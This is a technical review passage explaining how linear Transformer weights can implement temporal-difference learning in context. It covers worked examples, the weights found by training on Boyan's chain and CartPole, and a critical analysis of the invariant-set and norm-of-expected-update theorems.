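Use one-hot features, meaning that A is $(1,0)$ and B is $(0,1)$, so that each entry of $w$ is the estimate for one state. To keep chance out of the example, list each state once and replace the sampled next state with the exact average over next states. Wang, Chandra and Zhang use this kind of prompt in their proofs. The average next state is $(0.5,0.5)$, and discounting makes it $(0.25,0.25)$. With A as the query, the prompt is

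$$Z_0=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\0.25&0.25&0\\0.25&0.25&0\\1&0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

In the first layer, only A's column has a nonzero bottom entry, so only A's column contributes. Its scores with the columns for A, B and the query are $-0.75$, $0.25$ and $-1$. The bottom row therefore changes from $(1,0,0)$ to $(0.25,0.25,-1)$. Flipping the sign of the last entry gives an estimate of 1 for state A. Later layers work in the same way:

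| Layers completed | Estimates for A and B | Bottom row of the prompt | Remaining error for A and B |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.125, −1.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.375, 0.375 | 0.0625, 0.0625, −1.375 | 0.125, 0.125 |

After the first layer, the error halves at every layer. After ten layers it is below 0.001.

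### A layer as the Bellman operator

The Bellman operator takes any guess at the value of each state and returns a new guess, which is the reward in that state plus the discounted average of the old guess over the next states. The true value function is the only guess that the operator leaves unchanged.

In the setting of the example, a layer applies this operator once. Let $K$ be the matrix of transition probabilities and $r$ the vector of rewards. With one-hot features and each state listed once, the TD update becomes

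$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\big(r+\gamma Kw_l-w_l\big)=r+\gamma Kw_l.$$

The old estimate cancels, which leaves the Bellman operator. Starting from zero, the layers build up the sum

$$w_l=r+\gamma Kr+(\gamma K)^2r+\dots+(\gamma K)^{l-1}r.$$

So a network with $l$ layers counts the first $l$ expected rewards correctly and leaves out the rest. The missing part is $(\gamma K)^l v$, whose entries can't exceed $\gamma^l$ times the largest absolute state value in magnitude. It shrinks to zero as $l$ grows, which is how Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove that the output converges to the true value.

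The guarantee weakens as future rewards get more weight. Bringing the error below 1% of the largest value takes seven layers with a discount factor of 0.5 and 44 layers with a discount factor of 0.9.

When a prompt lists every state with its exact transition probabilities, nothing about the task is left to discover, so the network is planning with a known model, which is learning only in a loose sense. Wang, Chandra and Zhang acknowledge that such prompts can hardly occur in practice. The derivation for sampled transitions doesn't need them, but its updates only approximate the Bellman operator.

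### Depth in place of training time

An ordinary TD learner improves its estimate by repeatedly updating stored weights. In the Transformer, each layer performs one update, so a 15-layer network makes 15 updates and then outputs its estimate. The next query starts again from $w_0=0$, and only the context carries over.

Extra layers can't make up for missing data. They bring the value estimates closer to what the sampled transitions imply, which can differ from the true values when the context holds few transitions. Suppose the context holds one short trajectory through the two-state process, from A to B and then to B again. In these data, A always leads to B, and B always leads to itself. The first layer estimates the values of A and B as 1 and 0. Both TD errors are then zero, so more layers would change nothing. The true values are 1.5 and 0.5, and more transitions would bring the implied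 values closer to them.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues tested a 15-layer Transformer with weights of this form on 300 random tasks, each with five to ten states and a discount factor of 0.9. They used the same weights for every task, and the average error in the value estimates fell as the context grew. One set of weights can serve all these tasks because the matrices depend only on the number of features per state. The prompt supplies the transitions, rewards and discount factor.

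Every layer does the same job, so all the layers can share the same weights. A Transformer that applies one set of parameters repeatedly is called a looped Transformer, though Wang, Blaser and colleagues call it autoregressive. With four features per state, $P$ and $Q$ have 81 entries each, so a looped network of any depth has 162 parameters. Gatmiry and colleagues describe looped models as a natural choice for iterative procedures, because parameter sharing can favour solutions that repeat a step.

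But sharing weights doesn't force a network to repeat the same step. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes Transformers trained to follow eight links through a graph from a given starting point, with supervision only on the final answer. One model ran its shared block eight times and another ran it six times. The predictions after each loop suggest that a single model could perform different computations in different loops. The in-context TD weights do repeat the same step, but we know this from their derivation rather than from the weight sharing.

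### The free matrix

With a general $C$, and with the division by context length that Wang, Blaser and colleagues include in each layer, the update is

$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\frac{1}{m}\,C\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(R_i+\gamma w_l^\top\phi_i-w_l^\top\phi_{i-1}\big)\phi_{i-1}.$$

If $C=\alpha I$, then $\alpha$ is a step size. In the two-state example, $m=2$, so $C=2I$ reproduces the table. With $C=I$, each layer makes updates half as large, and the average error falls by a quarter per layer instead of a half. Real trajectories visit the same state many times. Without dividing by $m$, a state that occurs five times would receive five full-sized corrections at once, and the estimates could overshoot further at each layer.

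Any other $C$ is a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales and mixes the components of an update, usually to speed up convergence. A well-chosen one can help a great deal. In the two-state example without the division by $m$, take

$$C=(I-\gamma K)^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first layer then gives $w_1=Cr=(1.5,0.5)$, which is the exact answer, but only because $C$ already contains the solution for this task's transition probabilities. $C$ would be wrong for a task with different ones. A fixed preconditioner can encode only what the tasks have in common, so the Transformer has to get the rest from the context.

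So a family of weights implements in-context TD, even without counting trivial variations such as doubling $P$ and halving $Q$. Mo and colleagues also find that many different weights implement one update in their construction.

### One layer is a special case

With only one layer, a second configuration also works, which keeps the block $-C^\top$ in the top left of $Q$ but sets the block $C^\top$ beside it to zero. The $C^\top$ block multiplies the next-state features of the column being updated. The query column has no next-state features, so the block affects only the context columns, where it turns rewards into TD errors for the next layer. A one-layer model has no next layer, so removing the block doesn't change the output.

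The single layer computes

$$w_1=\frac{1}{m}\,C\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_i\,\phi_{i-1}.$$

Wang, Blaser and colleagues prove that this is a TD update starting from zero. Starting from zero removes the next states from the formula, so it is also one gradient step towards predicting the immediate reward. TD is distinctive because it updates an estimate using another estimate, and a single layer has no earlier estimate to use. Results about one-layer networks are therefore weaker evidence about TD than they may sound.

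The two configurations give different results from the second layer onward. In the two-state example, both give $(1,0)$ after one layer. The second configuration then stays at $(1,0)$ however many layers follow, because it predicts only immediate rewards and $(1,0)$ already matches them exactly.

### Other algorithms in the same architecture

Wang, Blaser and colleagues also constructed weights for three other methods of policy evaluation. The residual gradient method needs the smallest change. Filling in the second row of blocks in $Q$ restores the term that TD leaves out:

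$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}-C^\top&C^\top&0\\C^\top&-C^\top&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The factor $\phi_{i-1}$ at the end of the update becomes $\phi_{i-1}-\gamma\phi_i$, and everything else stays the same. In the two-state example with $C=I$ and no division by $m$, the first layer gives $(0.75,-0.25)$, and each later layer removes a quarter of the remaining error. After three layers the error is 0.42, compared with 0.125 for TD. When next states are sampled from random transitions, the method also generally converges to the wrong values, even with unlimited data.

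The second method, TD($\lambda$), passes each TD error back to earlier states as well as to the one the agent has just left, with less weight the further back they lie. When $\lambda=0$ it is ordinary TD, and when $\lambda=1$ it recovers Monte Carlo learning. Here $P$ and $Q$ don't change at all. The change is in the mask, which now has powers of $\lambda$ below its diagonal:

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ \lambda&1&0&0\\ \lambda^2&\lambda&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad\text{(three transitions and a query)}.$$

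In the third row, the TD error of the third transition affects the third state in full, the second state by a factor of $\lambda$ and the first by $\lambda^2$. In the standard algorithm this influence fades by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, so an exact match would need powers of $\gamma\lambda$ in the mask. The order of the columns now matters too, whereas the ordinary TD construction gives the same answer if the transitions are shuffled. Because the mask is a fixed part of the architecture, the designer sets $\lambda$, and training $P$ and $Q$ wouldn't change it.

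Average-reward TD needs a more complex construction than discounted TD. In the average-reward setting, the value of a state is the expected undiscounted sum of future rewards, after subtracting the long-run average reward from each. The algorithm must therefore estimate both the average reward and the values. The discounted construction can't do this without changes, because its first layer overwrites the rewards with TD errors.

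Wang, Blaser and colleagues add a row of zeros to the prompt as memory and use two attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel in the same layer. The first head reads the reward row, and its mask subtracts from each reward the average of the rewards up to that point. The second head reads the memory row, which holds the part of each TD error that depends on the current value estimates. The layer adds the two results and writes them to the memory row, leaving the rewards unchanged. The answer is the query's entry in the memory row, again with its sign flipped.

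### What the construction proves

These are exact results about particular weights. They are more informative than the universal approximation theorem, which establishes that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, because they show what each layer computes and how the error depends on depth.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues also show why attention suits TD learning. Even the first TD update multiplies a reward by the features of one state and then by the features of the query. They point out that a linear recurrent network can't form such products, since its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. They speculate that recurrent networks with common nonlinearities can't implement TD either. That seems too strong, because a wide enough nonlinear network can approximate multiplication, and the recurrent networks in the early experiments clearly did learn from context.

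However, the designers did much of the work by hand when they formatted the prompt. They put each state beside its successor, multiplied the successor by the discount factor in advance, and left an empty slot for the answer. An ordinary stream of states, actions and rewards has none of this structure, so a network reading one would first have to assemble the pieces itself. Linear attention is another simplification, which *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes with a related construction for softmax attention.

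Most importantly, the proof that these weights exist doesn't establish whether training would find them. The residual gradient weights use the same prompt, mask and number of layers as the TD weights and differ only in two blocks of $Q$, so the same architecture can run either algorithm. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained networks from random weights to test whether ordinary TD emerges, but they left that question open for their three other constructions.

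## Does training on value prediction produce these weights?

Training on value prediction does produce these weights in small linear Transformers, provided that the training tasks vary enough. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained randomly initialised networks to predict values and got the in-context TD weights, up to a scaling factor. Wang, Chandra and Zhang later got the same weights with deeper networks and with a second training rule. The proofs about minimisers are attempts to explain these experiments.

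### Multi-task TD training

The training method, multi-task TD, applies the TD update with added context to one random task after another:

1. Draw a random task, meaning transition probabilities, rewards and features.
2. Let the process run for 347 steps.
3. Take 30 consecutive transitions as the context and the state that comes next as the query. The network estimates the query's value.
4. Move everything forward by one step and estimate the value of the new query in the same way.
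5. Compute the TD error from the two estimates and the reward between the two queries, and adjust $P$ and $Q$ by the ordinary TD rule.
6. Continue to the end of the trajectory, which gives about 320 updates, and then draw a new task.

The procedure never compares $P$ and $Q$ with the construction.

The tasks are variants of Boyan's chain, an environment that Justin Boyan introduced in 1999 and researchers use to diagnose RL algorithms. This version has ten states in a line. State $i$ leads to state $i+1$ with probability $\epsilon$ and to state $i+2$ with probability $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is drawn at random for each state. The ninth state always leads to the tenth, which leads to any of the ten with random probabilities, so the process never ends. Each state's reward and four features are random numbers between −1 and 1.

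The features change from task to task, so the same feature vector may belong to a high-value state in one task and a low-value state in the next. The rewards are symmetric around zero, so the best guess from the query alone is always zero, and the network has to use the context to do better.

### What the trained network looked like

The main experiment used a three-layer network whose layers share one $P$ and one $Q$. All 162 entries of the two matrices were trainable. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained the network 30 times, using 4,000 tasks per run. Each run took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

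They couldn't compare the raw matrices directly with the construction, because doubling $P$ and halving $Q$, or flipping the sign of both, leaves the network's output unchanged, and TD with a different step size is still TD. So they divided each matrix by its largest absolute entry and flipped the signs of both where necessary. To match the construction with $C=I$, the resulting matrices must have a 1 in the bottom right corner of $P$, four entries of −1 on the diagonal of the top left block of $Q$, four entries of 1 on the diagonal of the block beside it, and zeros in the other 153 places.

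The average over the 30 runs matched this closely. The four diagonal entries in the top left block summed to nearly −4, and the four in the block beside it summed to nearly 4. The rescaling keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so each of the first four must be close to −1 and each of the other four close to 1. The construction allows other matrices $C$, but a multiple of the identity makes sense here because all the features come from the same symmetric distribution.

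Rescaling removes the step size, so the picture of the weights can't show whether the network's updates had the right size. To check this, Wang, Blaser and colleagues compared the network's outputs with TD's. They fitted a step size for TD, ran it on the same contexts for as many steps as the network had layers, and found that the difference between their value estimates approached zero during training. They also computed the linear function closest to the network's estimates, and its weight vector pointed in almost the same direction as TD's. A larger version of the experiment, with eight features, 20 states and contexts of 60 transitions, gave similar results.

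### One layer, several layers, separate layers

One-layer networks converged to the configuration without the block $C^\top$, which has no benefit when there is only one layer. The block appeared in networks with two, three and four layers, and the match with the construction improved with depth. The deeper networks are better evidence because a single layer of TD only fits the immediate rewards.

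Wang, Blaser and colleagues also trained networks in which every layer had its own parameters. Within a few hundred tasks the outputs were close to those of TD, but the weights matched the construction less closely. In a three-layer network, the first layer resembled the construction, while the $C^\top$ block grew weaker in the later layers. The researchers speculate that the layers take on slightly different roles. A simpler explanation for the last layer is that no layer follows it to use the TD errors it would compute for the context, so the block is as useless there as in a one-layer network.

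### Why TD and not the residual gradient method?

Training consistently led to TD, although the same architecture could have run the residual gradient method. Wang, Blaser and colleagues compare this with the field's history, in which researchers settled on TD after much trial and error with the alternatives.

The comparison has some merit. A three-layer network makes three updates, so an objective that measures only prediction accuracy should favour whichever algorithm comes closest to the true values in three updates. In the two-state example, that algorithm was clearly TD.

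But the rule that trained the network was itself TD, so one might suspect that the network somehow mirrored it. Wang, Chandra and Zhang tested this by training one set of networks with TD and another with Monte Carlo. Their set-up differs from the earlier one in several other ways:

| | Wang, Blaser and colleagues | Wang, Chandra and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, with shared parameters | 3 | 30 |
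| States per task | 10 | 5 |
| Features | 4 random numbers per state | one-hot |
| Context during training | 30 sampled transitions | each state once, with exact transition probabilities |
| Training rule | TD | TD or Monte Carlo |
| Tasks per run | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Runs | 30 | 20 for each rule |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Multi-task Monte Carlo training estimated the return from each query state by simulating the process for 200 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, later rewards hardly count. Each task supplied 64 queries and one update averaged over them. Because of the simulations, training took 15 hours, compared with 50 minutes for TD training.

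Both training rules produced the in-context TD weights with mild noise, which looked similar in the two cases. So the in-context algorithm was not a copy of the training rule. Monte Carlo training never uses the network's own estimates as targets, yet the layers of a network trained this way use one estimate to update another.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether training would produce TD rather than Monte Carlo as the network's inner algorithm. The context lists each state once, so it contains no observed returns to learn from. Also, $L$ layers of TD on such a context give the expected return over $L$ steps, the same value that averaging returns would give.

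In the earlier experiment, every entry could change during training. Wang, Chandra and Zhang don't say, in the main text or the appendix, whether this was also true of theirs. They write that they inherited most settings from the earlier work, which suggests that it was. But their theory covers only matrices in which the last row and column of $Q$ and all of $P$ except part of its bottom row are fixed in advance. With five states, this leaves 110 of 242 entries free. If the experiments used the same restriction, more than half of the pattern was set before training began.

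### Error against context length

After training, Wang, Chandra and Zhang froze the weights and tested the networks on new chains, ten for each run. The networks now received sampled trajectories of 5 to 100 transitions as context, instead of exact transition probabilities. For both kinds of training, the mean squared error of the value estimates fell steadily as the context grew.

This test is harder than it may look. During training, every context had five columns and no sampling noise. At test time the contexts were noisy and up to 20 times as long, so a network that had merely adapted to the training format would have had no particular reason to improve. (The formula they give for a layer doesn't divide by the length of the context, but with 100 transitions the estimates would then blow up, so the code presumably includes the division, as the earlier network did.)

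The weights also emerged in networks with 5, 10 and 60 layers and on chains with 3 and 10 states. The same weights emerged when the training tasks came from a different family, called Loop, in which the states form a ring with random extra connections. The errors of these Loop-trained networks on Boyan's chain again fell with longer contexts. This is good evidence that the networks had learned a general method for this kind of prompt rather than facts about one type of process.

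### How varied do the tasks have to be?

Wang, Blaser and colleagues briefly mention that in-context TD did not emerge when either the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task. They conclude that the task distribution has to be "difficult" enough. They give no measurements for these cases and don't describe what the networks learned instead.

A plausible reason is that the weights can store whatever the tasks have in common, as the preconditioner $C$ did when it contained the solution to the two-state example. Even an approximate shortcut of this kind could easily be more accurate than three steps of TD. With a discount factor of 0.9, three exact steps can leave an error as large as 73% of the largest value.

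However, the later experiment also used the same one-hot feature vectors in every task, and the TD weights still emerged. Neither paper discusses this discrepancy. Greater depth can't fully account for it, because five layers were enough, and five steps can still leave an error of 59%. Perhaps the exact transition probabilities in the context explain the difference, since they made it less useful for the network to rely on what is typical of the chains. "Difficult enough" is a rule of thumb, and nobody has established when it fails.

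### Softmax, CartPole and a recurrent network

In an appendix, Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer network with ordinary softmax attention on the same tasks. The construction is for linear attention, so they could compare only the network's outputs with TD's. The value estimates stayed close to those of linear TD, and the best linear approximation to them became more like TD's during training. But the network's response to small changes in the query's features became less like TD's, probably because a softmax network isn't linear in the query. On tasks whose true values are a linear function of the features, this measure improved too. These comparisons show that the softmax network behaved somewhat like TD, but they don't show how it computed its answers.

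Another appendix uses CartPole, a standard control problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Each task had its own gravity, masses, pole length, force and time step, and a policy that pushed at random with a fixed bias to one side. After 10,000 tasks with contexts of 250 transitions, the weights again converged to the construction, with some noise. The dynamics are more realistic than those of Boyan's chain, but the rewards and features are just as artificial. They were random numbers attached to regions of the state space, so the values were unrelated to balancing the pole.

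Only one architecture failed, a recurrent network with three layers of four units. Its error fell over the first 1,000 tasks, but with its weights frozen it did worse as the context grew, whereas in-context learning would make it do better. Wang, Blaser and colleagues think this supports their suspicion that recurrent networks can't implement TD. A lack of memory could explain it just as well. With four features, a batch TD update depends on the context through a $4\times4$ matrix and a vector of length four, which is 20 numbers, and this network had only 12 units to hold them.

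### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for the narrow claim is strong. The weights appeared repeatedly across runs, at several depths, in three kinds of environment and under two training rules. Researchers can also read them directly instead of inferring an algorithm from behaviour.

Although the initial weights were random, the designers had already laid out the prompt to suit TD, so training only had to find the right nine entries out of 162. Finding them is still a real result, because nothing in the loss refers to those entries, but it is much less than learning TD from a raw stream of experience. It is also weak evidence about large networks, which have many more ways to predict values.

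The experiments also come from a single research group. No other group appears to have published a replication of the basic experiment, which trains a network from random weights on value prediction alone. The group's follow-ups on softmax attention (Xie, Chen and colleagues) and chain of thought (Xie, Chandra and colleagues) again use Boyan's chain.

The closest independent work uses different training setups. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) recovered the TD weights in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, but they held $P$ fixed and trained on an auxiliary objective with only one minimum. Mo and colleagues found the predicted weight structure for Q-learning, but their network learned by matching the updates of a Q-learning teacher. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) also uses a teacher,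 for two other control methods. These results make it more believable that gradient-based training can find such weights, but they don't show that training on value prediction alone does.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, come closest to testing this on harder problems. They set the attention weights of a nonlinear Transformer by hand, so that each layer performs a TD update, and trained only the step sizes. On simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, the TD error fell during training. The linear Transformer of Wang, Blaser and colleagues did poorly on the same tasks, which He and colleagues attribute to its being limited to linear value functions.

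## What has been proved about these weights as minimisers of the training loss?

The group that ran the experiments also proved two theorems relevant to why training produced the in-context TD weights. In 2024, Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that if a one-layer network's weights already have roughly the right form, further TD training preserves that form on average. In 2025, Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that at the in-context TD weights, the average training update shrinks to zero as the network gets deeper. In that limit, the weights minimise a loss that measures the size of the average update. Neither theorem shows that training from random weights will reach the in-context TD weights.

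### A form that training preserves

Training a network to learn regression in context is gradient descent on a loss, so researchers can analyse that loss directly. TD training has no such loss, so Wang, Blaser and colleagues looked for an invariant set of parameters. Once the parameters are in this set, the expected update keeps them there.

They simplified the experiment by using a single layer and by replacing each sampled update with its average over tasks and trajectories:

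$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha_k\Delta(\theta_k),\qquad \Delta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R+\gamma\,\mathrm{TF}_\theta(Z')-\mathrm{TF}_\theta(Z))\,\nabla\mathrm{TF}_\theta(Z)\big].$$

Here $Z$ and $Z'$ are prompts whose queries are consecutive states, and $R$ is the reward between them. The invariant set contains all parameters of the form

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&\eta\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}cI&0&0\\c'I&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix},$$

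where $\eta$, $c$ and $c'$ can be any numbers. With these weights, the network's value estimate is

$$-\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m R_i\,\big(c\,\phi_{i-1}+c'\gamma\phi_i\big)^\top\phi_q.$$

If $c'=0$, this is one TD step from zero with step size $-\eta c$. If $c'$ isn't zero, the network also credits each reward to the state that came after it, which TD doesn't do. So only part of the set performs in-context TD. Even when $c'=0$, a positive $\eta c$ makes the step go in the wrong direction. If all three numbers are zero, the network ignores its context and estimates every value as zero.

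The theorem assumes that the features are independent of the transition probabilities and rewards, and that reordering the features or flipping the sign of any of them doesn't change their distribution. Independent random numbers between −1 and 1, as in the main experiment on Boyan's chain, satisfy both conditions. The one-hot features of the later experiments don't, since flipping a sign would turn a 1 into a −1.

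The proof uses these symmetries. Inside the set, the estimates depend on the features only through inner products between states. Flipping the sign of every feature leaves these inner products unchanged, so the estimates and TD errors don't change either. But it reverses the gradient for the entries of $P$ that multiply features. A task and its sign-flipped version are equally likely, so their contributions to the gradient cancel, and these entries stay at zero.

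A similar argument covers the two blocks of $Q$. The gradient for the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ contains the product of feature $i$ of a context state and feature $j$ of the query. Flipping the sign of feature $i$ alone flips the sign of this product unless $i=j$, so the off-diagonal entries receive no update on average. Reordering the features shows that all diagonal entries receive the same average update. Each block therefore changes by a multiple of the identity and stays in the set.

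### Why this falls short of convergence

This invariant set has only three free numbers. With four features, $P$ and $Q$ have 162 entries, 45 of which affect the output of a one-layer network. The set's small size makes its invariance informative, since the set of all possible parameters is trivially invariant. But random initial weights have essentially no chance of lying exactly in such a small set, and the theorem doesn't establish that training moves towards it.

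An invariant set does not necessarily attract nearby points. The set containing only zero is invariant under both $x\leftarrow0.9x$ and $x\leftarrow1.1x$, because $x$ stays at zero if it starts there. But if $x$ starts at 0.01, the first rule moves it towards zero and the second moves it away. Ruling out the second behaviour in training would require analysing what training does to weights just outside the set.

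Real training also uses sampled updates. The cancellations in the proof hold only on average, so a single update will usually move the weights slightly out of the set. Whether later updates return them to it is the same open question.

The theorem also doesn't show that $c'$ stays at zero once it gets there. In the one-layer experiments $c'$ ended up near zero, so something must favour that part of the set, but the theorem doesn't show what. Wang, Chandra and Zhang list these limitations: the earlier analysis covers one layer, the set contains more than the weights that emerged, and convergence to the set remains unproved. Their own theorem covers many layers and one exact setting of the weights, but it doesn't prove convergence either.

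### A loss for a method without one

The loss that Wang, Chandra and Zhang chose, the size of the average update, is known as the norm of the expected update (NEU). Richard Sutton and others developed methods in 2008 and 2009 that minimise the NEU for linear value estimates, and Wang, Chandra and Zhang extend the definition to any differentiable estimate. For a Transformer trained with multi-task TD, it is

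$$J(\theta)=\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(s)+\gamma\,\mathrm{TF}_\theta(s';C)-\mathrm{TF}_\theta(s;C)\big)\nabla_\theta\mathrm{TF}_\theta(s;C)\big]\Big\|_1.$$

The expectation is over random tasks, query states $s$ weighted by how often the process visits them, and next states $s'$. The norm sums the absolute values of the entries of the average update. This sum can't be negative, so any parameters with $J(\theta)=0$ are global minimisers.

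The two-state process from earlier illustrates this for an ordinary TD learner with one weight per state. The true values are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and the process spends half its time in each state. When both estimates are zero, the average TD errors are 1 in A and 0 in B. Each error is weighted by one half, so the average update is $(0.5,0)$ and the NEU is 0.5. When the estimates are $(1,0)$, both average TD errors are 0.25, so the NEU is 0.25. The NEU is zero at the true values.

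For linear estimates with independent features, the NEU is zero only at the solution TD converges to. A zero NEU is less informative for a Transformer, because the average update could be zero if the predictions are accurate, if the gradient is zero, or if contributions from different tasks cancel.

The NEU is also a "training loss" only in an unusual sense. TD changes the parameters in the direction of the expected update, which isn't guaranteed to make the next expected update smaller. When the NEU is zero, TD leaves the parameters unchanged on average, but this doesn't imply that TD reduces the NEU during training.

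### The network and the prompt

The theorem is about looped Transformers, and Wang, Chandra and Zhang also fix most of the entries in advance. With $n$ states, the matrices have the form

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\u&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}A&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},$$

where only the row $u$, with $2n$ entries, and the $2n\times2n$ matrix $A$ can change. The network can therefore write only to the bottom row of the prompt, and its attention scores depend only on the features. Fixing the corner of $P$ at 1 also removes the freedom to double $P$ and halve $Q$. The in-context TD weights are the case

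$$u=0,\qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}-I&I\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

This restriction limits what the theorem establishes. The NEU counts only the updates to $u$ and $A$, so the theorem doesn't rule out that training would change the other entries if they were free to vary. Zero would be the lowest possible value even without the restriction, since no norm can be negative.

The assumptions about the prompt matter more. As in the worked two-state example, the context lists each state once, with one-hot features and exact transition probabilities. In terms of the transition matrix $K$ and the reward vector $r$, the whole prompt is

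$$Z_0=\begin{bmatrix}I&\phi_q\\\gamma K^\top&0\\r^\top&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

### How the proof works

The proof multiplies an error that shrinks with depth by a gradient that grows much more slowly.

As shown earlier, the estimates after $L$ layers, $w_L$, are the sum of the first $L$ terms of $r+\gamma Kr+(\gamma K)^2r+\dots$, and they converge to the true values as $L$ grows. The training update, however, contains the network's TD error instead of its distance from the true value. Averaged over next states, the TD errors form the vector $r+\gamma Kw_L-w_L$. The first two terms are exactly what one more layer would produce, so

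$$r+\gamma Kw_L-w_L=w_{L+1}-w_L=(\gamma K)^L r.$$

Multiplying a vector by $K$ only averages its entries, so the size of the average TD error in any state is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest absolute reward. In the two-state example, three layers give estimates of 1.375 and 0.375. The average TD error is then 0.0625 in both states, within the bound of 0.125.

Because TD treats the target as a constant, its update multiplies the TD error by the gradient of the current estimate alone. This gradient doesn't depend on which next state occurs, so one can average the TD error over next states before multiplying by the gradient.

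A small error isn't enough by itself, because changing one entry of $A$ changes every layer of a looped network, and the effects could build up. If the gradient grew as fast as $(1/\gamma)^L$, the product of the error and the gradient might never vanish. Most of the appendix is spent proving that the gradient doesn't grow that fast.

Write $Y_l$ for the context part of the bottom row after $l$ layers, and $X$ for the rows above it, which never change. Then

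$$Y_{l+1}=Y_l+(uX+Y_l)X^\top AX.$$

At the in-context TD weights, $I+X^\top AX=\gamma K^\top$. So a disturbance to the bottom row reaches the next layer averaged over states and multiplied by $\gamma$, and no layer amplifies it. Each layer also adds a new contribution to the derivative with respect to $A$, because the layer itself uses $A$. Wang, Chandra and Zhang bound each new contribution by

$$\beta=n(1+\gamma)^2\|v\|_\infty,$$

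where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute state value. After $l$ layers, the derivative of any context entry is at most $l\beta$. The query's entry accumulates these effects over all the layers, so its derivative is at most

$$\beta(1+2+\dots+L)=\beta\,\frac{L^2+L}{2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $u$ has a similar bound. Adding up the separate entries introduces a factor of $2n$, which gives

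$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathrm{TF}_\theta\|_1\le\nu\,\frac{L^2+L}{2}+\xi L,\qquad \nu=2n\big(\beta+(1+\gamma)^2\big),\quad \xi=2n(1+\gamma).$$

Multiplying by the bound on the TD error gives the final result:

$$J(\theta^{\mathrm{TD}})\le \gamma^L\,C_r\Big(\nu\,\frac{L^2+L}{2}+\xi L\Big),$$

where $C_r$ is the largest absolute reward in a task, averaged over tasks. An exponential decay eventually outweighs quadratic growth, so the NEU goes to zero as $L$ goes to infinity. (The constant $\nu$ includes the largest state value, which differs between tasks, so the rewards need a common limit. In the experiments, they lay between −1 and 1.)

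One line of the appendix gives the bottom row after $l$ layers as $r-w_l$, which seems to leave out the term $\gamma Kw_l$ by mistake. In the two-state example, this formula gives zero after one layer, but the actual value is 0.25 in both context columns. The correct expression, $(\gamma K)^l r$, still satisfies the bound that the proof needs, so the theorem still holds.

### The bound at realistic depths

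Wang, Chandra and Zhang don't calculate the bound's value for a network of finite depth, but the appendix contains all the constants needed. The table uses the settings of their main experiment, with five states, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, so state values can be at most 10. The first four depths are those of the networks they trained.

| Layers $L$ | Largest possible average TD error, $0.9^L$ | $0.9^L(L^2+L)/2$ | Full bound on the NEU |
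|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.59 | 8.9 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 19 | 35,000 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 20 | 36,000 |
| 60 | 0.0018 | 3.3 | 6,100 |
| 130 | 0.0000011 | 0.0096 | 18 |

The bound gets worse until the network has about 19 layers, then improves, but it is still too weak to be useful at 30 layers. It doesn't fall below 0.01 until 130 layers if the constants are ignored, or 211 if they are included.

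The true NEU is much smaller than the theorem's bound. If training used only the two-state task, the NEU at the in-context TD weights would be about 0.30 with three layers, where the bound is 29, and about 0.0043 with ten layers, where the bound is 2.0.

Much of the slack comes from the gradient bound. The proof allows every layer to contribute equally, but the entries in the bottom row are TD errors, and they shrink by a factor of at least $\gamma$ per layer. The later layers therefore contribute less and less. If we use the correct expression $(\gamma K)^l r$ for the bottom row, the contributions form a convergent series, and the gradient obeys a limit that doesn't depend on depth:

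$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathrm{TF}_\theta\|_1\le \frac{n(1+\gamma)\|r\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}+\frac{n(1+\gamma)^2\|r\|_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the main experiment, this limit is 1,919. The bound on the NEU at 30 layers drops from about 36,000 to 81, and it falls below 0.01 at 116 layers. So the NEU vanishes as the number of layers grows, and faster than the published proof requires, but even the better bound is too weak to be much use for a 30-layer network.

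With a finite number of layers, the network's estimates are slightly wrong and the expected update at the in-context TD weights is generally not zero, so some other weights may have a lower NEU. Changing the depth also changes the loss, so the theorem is about a sequence of losses for increasingly deep networks. In the abstract, Wang, Chandra and Zhang call the weights "one of the global minimizers" without mentioning the limit. Their conference slides also omit it, but the theorem and the paper's conclusion include it.

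The theorem doesn't explain why the same weight pattern appeared in experiments even with five-layer networks, which are far from the limit. Training may end at nearby weights with the same pattern but a somewhat different step size. The published pictures show rescaled matrices, so they wouldn't reveal such a difference if it changed only the overall scale.

### Monte Carlo training

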